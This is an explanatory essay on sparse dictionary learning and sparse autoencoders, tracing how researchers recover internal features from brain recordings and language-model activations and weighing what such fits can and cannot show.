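# Recovering a system's internal features by sparse reconstruction, from brains to neural networks

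## What the method does and what it claims to recover

Sparse dictionary learning finds structure in recordings of a system's activity when nobody knows what the activity represents. The system may be a brain, where the recordings are the firing rates of neurons, or an artificial neural network, where they are the numbers (activations) that one layer produces. Both are black boxes in that researchers can record their activity but do not know their internal variables, even in a language model whose weights are all open to inspection. The method searches for a list of directions that can approximate each recording as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Researchers then propose that these directions are the units in which the system represents things. Neuroscientists developed the idea in the 1990s to explain the visual cortex, and it now underlies the sparse autoencoders that researchers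 use to interpret language models.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that a neuron in a large language model rarely corresponds to one clean property of the input. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Studying neurons one at a time is simpler than sparse reconstruction and sometimes works, but if the system's variables are not single neurons, they may still be directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across many neurons.

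### The model and the objective

The raw material is a large set of activity vectors. Each activity vector y is a list of n numbers, one per neuron or unit, from a single moment. The model is

y = Da + noise = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + noise.

D is the dictionary, a table with m columns. Each column dⱼ is an atom, a direction in the space of activity vectors. The list a is the code, and its m coefficients give the amount of each atom in y. All recordings share the same dictionary, but each has its own code. The noise term is the part of y that the sum doesn't account for. The support of a code is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients, and a code is k-sparse if its support has at most k members.

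The model is linear only in how it combines features. It assumes that once the network has computed the features, their directions add up in the activity vector. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, as Elhage and colleagues point out. For example, "this text is in French" is a complicated property of a string of characters.

Since both the dictionary and the codes are unknown, the fit has to choose them together. It minimizes

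Σᵢ ( ‖yᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ · cost(aᵢ) ), with every atom of length 1.

The squared distance between a recording and its rebuilt version is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much extra reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. The most literal measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero coefficients. L0 jumps whenever a coefficient leaves zero, and finding the best code under it is intractable in general, so many methods use L1, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use L1 to formulate the problem for both brains and artificial networks in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) replace the penalty with a hard limit of k non-zero coefficients per code.

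The L1 version fails without the length condition on the atoms. One could otherwise keep doubling every atom and halving every coefficient, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits the same model without solving a separate optimization problem for every recording, which is slow. Instead, a small network, the encoder, computes the code in one pass, typically with a linear map followed by a rule that sets most of the outputs to zero. The decoder holds the dictionary and multiplies it by the code. One unit of the code, together with its encoder weights and its atom, is a latent. Nelson and colleagues treat SAEs as statistical estimators for the older dictionary-learning problem and do not assume in advance that the latents mean anything. This caution is useful because most of what can go wrong with an SAE can already go wrong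 with the model in the equation above.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Take a dictionary with exactly as many atoms as dimensions, and let M be any invertible matrix. Then

Da = (DM)(M⁻¹a).

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹a reconstructs every recording exactly as well as D does with codes a, so infinitely many dictionaries can achieve zero reconstruction loss.

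For example, suppose two-dimensional recordings include (3, 0) and (0, 2). With atoms along the two axes, their codes are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Rotating both atoms by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), changes the codes to (2.12, −2.12) and (1.41, 1.41), but the reconstruction is still perfect.

In some layers, the network's own coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next weights undo the change, the model behaves identically but the embeddings have completely different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect the coordinate axes in such a layer to mean more than any other directions.

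A sparsity penalty can distinguish the two dictionaries. In the example, the recording (3, 0) has an L0 penalty of 1 and an L1 penalty of 3 with the original atoms, compared with 2 and 4.24 with the rotated ones. (The sum of squared coefficients is 9 with both dictionaries, so a penalty on squares would not distinguish them.) But this depends on the recordings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, contrasts two situations. If most examples activate one coordinate at a time, nearly any rotation makes the coefficients less sparse, so the original directions stand out. If both coordinates are always active, a rotation may not reduce sparsity, and no pair of directions is preferable to another. The optimization returns a dictionary in both situations, so obtaining atoms from a fit is not evidence that the recordings had sparse structure.

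### What no fit can recover

Some ambiguity remains however much data there is. The order of the atoms is arbitrary, because swapping columns 1 and 2 of D along with their coefficients doesn't change the fit. Latent 17 in one SAE therefore has no particular relation to latent 17 in another, and anyone who compares two fits must first match up their atoms.

The scale of an atom is also arbitrary, because a longer atom with a smaller coefficient gives the same product. Fixing every atom's length at 1 sets the scale only by convention, so a coefficient of 6 on one atom and 3 on another does not show that the system represents the first property twice as strongly as the second.

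An atom of length 1 can still change sign if its coefficients change sign too. Many SAEs prevent this by allowing only non-negative coefficients. A variable with two directions, such as warmer and colder, then needs two atoms pointing opposite ways. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many such pairs in trained SAEs.

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it except for the order, scale and sign of its elements. Nelson and colleagues make this measurable by comparing two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. Their definition requires both the dictionaries and the codes to agree closely after reordering and sign changes. It doesn't refer to true features, the variables that the system represents, because nobody has a list of them outside constructed test cases.

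### Superposition and overcomplete dictionaries

The examples so far had as many atoms as dimensions, but real systems may need more. Under the superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues state it, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. These directions interfere with each other, because activity along one looks like slight activity along its neighbors. When features are rare, few are active at once, so little interference builds up, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of what remains.

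*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives about the smallest possible example. Two independent features are each either 0 or 1, and each is on with probability p. The system stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The readout treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², because they cancel and h is 0, just as when both are off. The share of each feature's variance that the readout recovers is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% when features are on 5% of the time but only 57% when they are on 30% of the time. A purely linear readout recovers half the variance at any p, so good recovery requires both rare features and a nonlinear readout.

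Networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. These are toy models with synthetic inputs, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalize to real networks.

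Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles in a plane, one along each neuron's axis. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the directions still do not overlap and two dimensions still hold only two features. Their definition of superposition, which follows earlier work, therefore requires both that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can read each feature back to within a stated tolerance.

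If a system holds more features than its activity vector has dimensions, the dictionary must be overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than dimensions, to give each feature its own atom. Olshausen and Field (1997) considered codes with more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, before researchers applied the idea to neural networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies it to small language models. The paper assumes that the network has a set of unknown ground-truth features, and its stated aim is to find a dictionary in which each feature has an atom pointing in nearly the same direction.

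If a dictionary has one atom per dimension and the atoms are linearly independent, each activity vector has exactly one exact code. If the dictionary is overcomplete and spans the space, each vector has infinitely many exact codes, so a sparsity constraint is needed to select the codes as well as the dictionary.

### A dictionary of three atoms

Three atoms in two dimensions are enough to see this:

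d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6).

The atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ all have length 1. The atom d₃ overlaps with both of the others (its inner product is 0.8 with d₁ and 0.6 with d₂) and is a combination of them, d₃ = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂.

The activity vector y = (1.6, 1.2) is twice d₃, so the code (0, 0, 2) rebuilds it exactly. The code (1.6, 1.2, 0), which doesn't use d₃, also rebuilds it exactly. So does the code (1.6 − 0.8t, 1.2 − 0.6t, t) for any number t. For t = 1, the sum is 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂ + 1d₃ = (0.8 + 0.8, 0.6 + 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2).

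| Code (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Reconstruction loss | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The reconstruction loss is the same for all of these codes. Among all exact codes, (0, 0, 2) alone has the lowest value of both sparsity costs. L1 is a stand-in for the number of active atoms, but the two can rank codes differently. For example, the middle code has a lower L1 than the top one although it uses more atoms. The code (0, 0, 2) is the only 1-sparse code for y, which is an instance of the spark condition, the requirement that no two different k-sparse codes give the same activity vector.

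### Three claims about a dictionary

A researcher who has fitted a dictionary might claim that it describes the recordings sparsely, that it is the only dictionary that does, or that the system itself uses it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim of sparse description is the easiest to check. It requires a low reconstruction loss with few active atoms, preferably on recordings that were not used to fit the dictionary. Even if the claim is true, a quite different dictionary might do equally well.

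The claim of uniqueness is that the dictionary is identifiable. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate level of evidence, because a decoder may recover feature values accurately while the directions that generated the data remain undetermined. Supporting this claim requires either a theorem whose conditions the recordings meet or, at the least, stability, meaning agreement between independent fits to the same data. Nelson and colleagues call run-to-run agreement a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth, which seems hard to dispute, because two fits that return different dictionaries cannot both be right. But agreement is not sufficient. Zhao notes that if two true features always occur together in the recordings, reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions, so every fit might merge them in the same way. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some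 dictionaries, two encoders can share the dictionary and reconstruct equally accurately yet activate different atoms on the same inputs, so stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes.

The claim of use is that the rest of the system, downstream of the recording site, responds to these variables as such. Shi and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence for this claim. One can replace the activity with its reconstruction and see whether behavior is preserved, or change a single feature and see whether behavior changes through the expected pathway. The most demanding test is whether an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. They caution that these levels of evidence do not form a chain of logical implications, and that a substitute that preserves behavior does not necessarily reproduce the original computation. A convincing label is not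 sufficient evidence either, because a latent may be active only on references to one programming language and still have no effect on the output.

The three atoms show how one of the claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that the inputs to some system come in three kinds, and that every recording is a multiple of d₁, d₂ or d₃. The dictionary then describes each recording with a single atom, and no other set of three atoms can do so, apart from changes of order and scale. Suppose also that the next stage of the system reads only the first number in y. It then receives a₁ + 0.8a₃, so one unit of d₃ has the same effect as 0.8 units of d₁, and d₂ has no effect. The recordings do have a three-way structure, but it comes from the inputs, and the next stage has no separate variable for d₃. Changing y and observing the next stage would reveal this, but more recordings of y would not.

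## How the argument runs, from visual cortex to language models

The argument from a fitted dictionary to a claim about a system began with a theory of the senses. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that a sensory system should recode its input to reduce redundancy, ideally until its units are statistically independent. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a variable is. The joint entropy of a group of units is never more than the sum of their separate entropies, and the two are equal only if the units are independent. So if a code preserves the information in the input, lowering the separate entropies removes redundancy. Barlow called this goal a minimum-entropy code.

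David Field proposed that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image, though different images need different descriptors. In a code built on these descriptors, each unit's activity is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. That distribution has low entropy for its variance, whereas a bell curve has the highest entropy possible for a given variance. If Field was right about images, a sparse code is one way to get what Barlow wanted.

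### Learning a dictionary from photographs

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used these ideas to explain simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. A simple cell's receptive field is the part of the visual scene, and the pattern of light and dark within it, that drives the cell. These receptive fields are localized (covering a small area), oriented (responding best to edges at one angle) and bandpass (responding to detail within a limited range of sizes). Earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of patterns with all three properties from natural images.

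One earlier approach, principal components analysis (PCA), finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. On image patches, PCA gives patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble any known receptive field. The first few do look oriented, but Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from edgeless noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies as natural images.

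PCA fails because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which don't capture lines and edges. Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated this in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and synthesized a new image with the same statistics, but it had no lines. When they matched the statistics of 3 by 3 pixel blocks instead, the new image did have lines.

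Their own model is the same one as before, y = Da + noise, but y is now the list of pixel values in an image patch. They minimized

E = ‖y − Da‖² + λ Σⱼ S(aⱼ/σ),

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that makes it expensive to spread activity over many coefficients. They tried |x|, which gives the L1 penalty, as well as log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and all three gave similar results. To see the effect of log(1 + x²), take σ = 1 and compare the codes (5, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a sum of squares of 25, but (5, 0) costs 3.3 and (3, 4) costs 5.1. For each patch, Olshausen and Field found the code that minimized E with the atoms held fixed. They then changed the atoms slightly to lower the average of E over many patches.

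They tested the algorithm on artificial images first. Some were made of single pixels that were active independently, some of gratings (regular stripes), and some of Gabor functions (small striped patches that fade out at the edges). The Gabor functions overlapped, so they were not orthogonal. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered all three. This is good evidence that it can find sparse structure when the data contain it. The tests don't show what the algorithm does with data that are not sparse sums, because all three sets of images were sparse sums.

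For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field fitted 192 atoms to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. (A patch has 256 pixels, so this dictionary was not overcomplete, although the method allows it.) The atoms settled after about 400,000 patches, and the vast majority were localized, oriented and selective for one scale. They then measured each unit's receptive field much as a physiologist would, with single spots of light at every position, and found that it looked very similar to the unit's atom. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in simple cells, and the average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2. Olshausen and Field called these values reasonably similar, which seems fair for the general form but not for the exact shape.

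The codes also became sparser during training. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 0 for a bell curve, rose from 7 with random atoms to 20 with learned ones. Entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The kurtosis of 7 shows that the penalty produces heavy-tailed codes even with random atoms, so sparse codes alone are not a sign that the atoms are right, here or in later work.

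### Fitting images and fitting activity

Olshausen and Field fitted their model to photographs, not to neurons, and drew their conclusion about the brain by resemblance. If natural images have sparse structure, a system that codes them sparsely will have filters like the model's. The cortex has such filters, so perhaps it codes images sparsely.

Two objectives, preserving information and being sparse, are enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells without anyone building in edges by hand. But we can't infer from this that the cortex has these objectives, because other objectives might lead to the same filters. Olshausen and Field thought that maximizing statistical independence might well give similar results. They also left some properties of the cells unexplained, such as selectivity for the direction of motion.

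A resemblance argument is stronger if the model also predicts something it was not designed to explain. Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper examined what happens when the atoms overlap. A sparse code then uses only the atoms needed to reconstruct the image, so each unit's response depends on which other units are active and is no longer a purely linear function of the image. This offers a possible explanation for the weak nonlinearities seen in simple cells. Whether the cortex codes sparsely still has to be tested with recordings.

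With an SAE, y is the system's own activity, so there is no need to infer the system's structure from the structure of images. But the result is harder to check. Physiologists had measured simple cells long before the 1996 model, and their measurements could have contradicted it. Nobody has an independent list of a language model's features to compare with an SAE's atoms.

Fitting the system's activity also does not guarantee that the structure belongs to the system. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, point out that activations reflect both the data and what the model does to the data. A dictionary may therefore pick up structure that comes only from the inputs, as in the earlier example with three atoms. But the SAE fit uses no information about what happens downstream of the recording site, so the results of interventions provide independent evidence,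 as the physiological measurements did for Olshausen and Field.

### Word embeddings

The first applications to language decomposed word embeddings. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues computed sparse, non-negative codes for word vectors and tested them on people. In this kind of test, people see several words that score highly on one dimension, plus an intruder they have to find. Precision was 46% for a standard dense method and 92% for the sparse codes. The sparse dimensions were much easier to interpret, but the two kinds of code predicted human behavior and brain scans about equally well, so there was no sign that the sparse ones were closer to what the brain uses.

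Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had a more specific hypothesis about what the atoms are. A word such as "tie" has one embedding but several senses. They proposed that this embedding is a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have if each were a separate word, with each weight equal to the sense's share of the word's occurrences. If "tie" meant clothing 60% of the time and a drawn match 40% of the time, its embedding would be about 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the drawn-match vector.

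They derived this from a simplified model of text in which a topic vector c drifts slowly and each word w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's embedding. In this model, a word's embedding is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of its contexts. The contexts of "tie" are a mixture of clothing and sports contexts, so their average is also a mixture, and the linear transformation preserves it.

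To test this, they made words with known senses. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with one made-up word, and trained embeddings for the made-up words. They then compared each embedding with the predicted weighted sum, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With ten pairs, the average similarity was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. The test is unusually direct because the components were known and the embeddings were trained on real text. But the match is only approximate, and the test requires knowing the senses in advance.

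The senses of a real word are unknown, and its vector alone is not enough to determine them. Arora and colleagues therefore fitted one dictionary to the whole vocabulary, so that the clothing sense of "tie" would have to share an atom with words like "trousers". They used 300-dimensional embeddings and at most five atoms per word. They chose the number of atoms, about 2,000, by repeating the fit from different random starts. With that many, a large fraction of the atoms in one fit had a very close match in another.

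Four of the five atoms for "tie" relate to plausible contexts for the word: clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches and electrical wiring. The fifth, which relates to opera singers, shows how the method fails. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often mistakes. If a code allows too many non-zero coefficients, they explain, some of them are small, and atoms with small coefficients can't be told apart from noise.

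They also tested recovery with a "police lineup." The algorithm gets an ambiguous word and 20 senses, each described by eight related words, and has to pick out the word's true senses. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, roughly matching graduate students who were not native English speakers. The scoring used the word's original vector as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to separate all the senses in an English dictionary. The test therefore supports the method as a whole more than any particular atom. Because an embedding is just a stored vector, the test also doesn't show how a network uses it.

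### Transformer factors

Later work decomposed the activity inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer represents each token (roughly a word or part of a word) by a vector. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so that output can persist through later layers. The running total is called the residual stream.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to vectors from all 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer. They used non-negative codes with an L1 penalty and interpreted each atom by reading the texts on which its coefficient was largest. Bruno Olshausen was a co-author, which links the work directly to visual neuroscience.

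One atom became active on the word "left". In the input layer, its coefficient was about the same for every sense of the word. By layer 4, it was high when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the house", and low otherwise. Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus in which people had labeled every word's part of speech. A simple classifier given only this coefficient distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained further to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. This is strong evidence that the coefficient encodes whether "left" is a verb, though researchers first had to choose which atom to test and what to test it for.

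They also wrote texts to test their labels. They had labeled one atom "consecutive adjectives" because it was active on phrases like "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun".

| Change to the text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original phrase | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
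| Unrelated text with a quotation mark | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took these values as confirmation of the label. But the coefficient is lower for a full list of neutral adjectives than for a phrase with most of the adjectives removed. This suggests that the atom is also related to praise and blame, which the label leaves out. All of their evidence concerns which inputs activate an atom. They did not test how changing the atoms' coefficients inside BERT would affect its output.

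### Sparse autoencoders

The superposition hypothesis gave researchers a reason to expect a network's features to be hidden in this way, and prompted several groups to look for a way to extract them. The interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI company Conjecture, started with artificial activity vectors made from known features. Contrary to some initial expectations, a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty was enough to recover the features.

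In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge explain that they trained many autoencoders with different penalties and dictionary sizes, and scored them by mean max cosine similarity. This score is the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any dictionary atom, averaged over the features. Their results on language-model activity at first looked substantially different from those on artificial data. The two looked more alike when they tried a minuscule language model, but they described that update as very small and tentative.

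*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The paper relies on Sharkey's toy experiments and existing theory for the claim that an L1 penalty can recover the features behind the data. Its own experiments test for results one would expect if recovery had worked.

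One prediction is that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be easy to interpret. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each latent from texts that activate it. A second model used the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts, and the latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, SAE latents scored higher than single neurons, random directions and principal components. They also scored higher than directions found by independent component analysis, which looks for non-Gaussian activity, but that advantage had disappeared by layer 4. In the last layer, SAEs were barely better than the alternatives. The scores were not high in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

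A few atoms should also account for a specific behavior. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues also ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied selected coefficients from that run into the Bob run, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to those of the Vanessa run. They needed to copy fewer SAE coefficients than principal components to get equally close. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

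The dictionaries were far from complete, however. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activity in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The model's uncertainty about the next token went from roughly that of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 40, so the reconstruction had lost a lot of the information the model uses to predict it.

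Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a much simpler system in more detail. They trained a one-layer transformer and recorded the activity of the 512 neurons in its MLP, the part of a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. They fitted SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to 8 billion activity vectors, and focused on one with 4,096.

Bricken and colleagues' best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent is highly active and 25% when it is barely active, so the label fits strong activity much better than weak activity. No single neuron corresponds to the latent. Setting the latent's coefficient to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce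 Arabic script. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's. Bricken and colleagues say they picked examples like this that are easy to analyze.

To judge how interpretable typical latents are, one author scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The samples covered the whole range of activity, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the texts that activate them most. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant that the unit was quite interpretable. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

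Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the latents merely reflected the structure of text. They randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and fitted a new SAE to the resulting model. Many of the new SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training gives the activity richer structure than the distribution of tokens does alone. This conclusion depends on people's interpretations of the latents, and automatic measures may not detect the difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE quality metrics are broadly similar for random and trained transformers.

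In 2024, researchers applied SAEs to large language models. In a table of the field's results, Klindt and colleagues describe Templeton and colleagues' (2024) finding as qualitative interpretability, the same description they give BERT's transformer factors and the one-layer model. They also credit Templeton and colleagues with features that connect text and images. Juang and colleagues (2024) scored interpretability automatically. The systems were much larger than before, but judging by this table, the type of evidence had changed little. Negative results followed in 2025.

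### Five premises

Bricken and colleagues explicitly leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". To get from a fitted dictionary to the stronger of these conclusions, one needs five premises:

1. The system's activity is a sparse sum of fixed directions, plus a little noise.
2. Only one such sum fits the recordings.
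3. The dictionary with the best score on the objective is the true one.
4. The fitting procedure reaches that dictionary.
5. The system uses the coefficients of these directions as its variables.

If the first four are true, the atoms are the directions that make up the activity. The fifth is the claim of use.

Klindt and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument in three steps. They argue that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding then undoes that transformation, and measures of interpretability serve as a check. The first step gives a reason to believe activity is a sum of fixed directions, which most SAE work assumes. But it also relies on strong assumptions, such as that every variable matters for the task.

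Experiments on language models have given little direct support to the premise that only one sparse sum fits. Cunningham and colleagues varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. If there were a single correct decomposition, one might expect a bend in the curve at the right number of active atoms, below which the reconstruction suddenly gets much worse. They took the absence of a bend as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, but noted that confirming this would require many more experiments.

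Even if the true directions exist, they may not get the best score. Suppose a system has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), that are often active together and produce the recording (1, 1). The true atoms reconstruct it with two active coefficients and an L1 norm of 2. Adding a third atom, (0.71, 0.71), allows the dictionary to reconstruct it with a single coefficient of 1.41. The larger dictionary scores better under both L0 and L1, even though its third atom doesn't correspond to a single feature.

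Bricken and colleagues ran into a related problem when they looked for a better way to compare dictionaries. They tried a criterion similar to Barlow's, under which the best dictionary minimizes the total information in the autoencoder and the data. The results did not generally match their judgment of which latents were interpretable, and some fits with hundreds of active latents per token scored better than much sparser ones. They ended up using a combination of manual inspection, reconstruction loss, the number and frequency of active latents, and toy models.

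In practice, the optimization can get stuck before it reaches the best dictionary, though Olshausen and Field's artificial images and Sharkey's toy data show that it can succeed when the answer is known. Bricken and colleagues chose not to use the most powerful procedure available. Finding the exact sparse code is intractable, so the network can't be doing it, and a very strong algorithm might extract features that are present in the activity but that the network itself can't read. An SAE's encoder is less likely to do this because it has about the same computing power as one of the network's own layers. Choosing it in effect meant accepting a weaker fit to make the last premise more plausible.

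Interventions test the last premise, and the SAE papers provide better evidence for it than the earlier work does. Removing the Arabic latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the latent is probably relevant to the model. But an effect on the output doesn't show that the atom is one of the system's own units, because changing the activity along any direction that overlaps with one the system uses will have some effect. In the three-atom example, removing d₃ would change the output, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the system had a variable for d₃.

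## Whether the system's activity is a sparse sum of directions

The premise that activity is a sparse sum of fixed directions assumes that features add, so that two features together produce the sum of their separate contributions, that each feature occupies a single direction, and that only a few features are active at once. Researchers often call this combination the linear representation hypothesis (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Concepts*). A network can satisfy some of these assumptions and violate others. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, no single direction represents them, but the circle can still add to whatever else the network represents.

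### Do features add?

Klindt and colleagues tested whether a vision network's activity for two objects together is the sum of its activity for each one. They added the network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its activity for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than the baseline similarity between the two separate pictures. Raw pixels showed no such effect in the same test. But the comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it can't distinguish a sum from an average.

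The usual test in language models uses analogies. If "capital of" is a fixed direction, then Vienna minus Austria should equal Bern minus Switzerland, so the four points should form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues found that such quadruples are typically far from parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. Part of the reason is word length, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The quadruples came much closer to parallelograms when they removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labeled groups. The effect of word length is compatible with a sum of directions, because length may be another feature in the sum. However, the analysis uses the group labels to choose its directions, so we would expect some improvement anyway.

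Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this less directly by trying to predict the squared length of an activity vector with a linear function of that vector. Squared length is not normally linear, but it can be if the activity is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either off or on. If there are two such features, with strengths 2 and 3, the possible squared lengths are 0, 4, 9 and 13, and the linear function 2y₁ + 3y₂ gives exactly these values, where y₁ and y₂ are the activity along each feature. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear function predicted squared length almost perfectly. A sum of nearly perpendicular features would produce this result, but activity dominated by one large and fairly steady component could too.

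### One direction each, and few at a time

There is good evidence that some features have their own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier work that found directions for the truth of a statement, the longitude and latitude of places, and people's years of birth. But a search for directions can't find features that lack one, so we can't infer from these results what share of all features have a direction.

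Sparsity is harder to check because the fit imposes it. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues can't settle the question, because the researchers chose how sparse the inputs were. One of those models computed absolute values with its features in superposition, which shows that a network can compute with features stored that way. A later toy model, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), represented frequent features better than rare ones. Changing its weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) changed the degree of superposition, even with the same data.

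The main evidence that activity in real models is a sparse sum of directions is that sparse codes reconstruct most of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that explain more than 85% of the variance with 64 to 256 active latents. This supports a sparse description, but dense activity could be reconstructed equally well if it varied mostly along a few hundred directions.

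### Features that lie on curves

Engels and colleagues define when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as might happen with breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because, under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

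Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model, represents the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. From interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they concluded that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. But later work by Feucht and colleagues, cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), describes a model that represents a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the computation.

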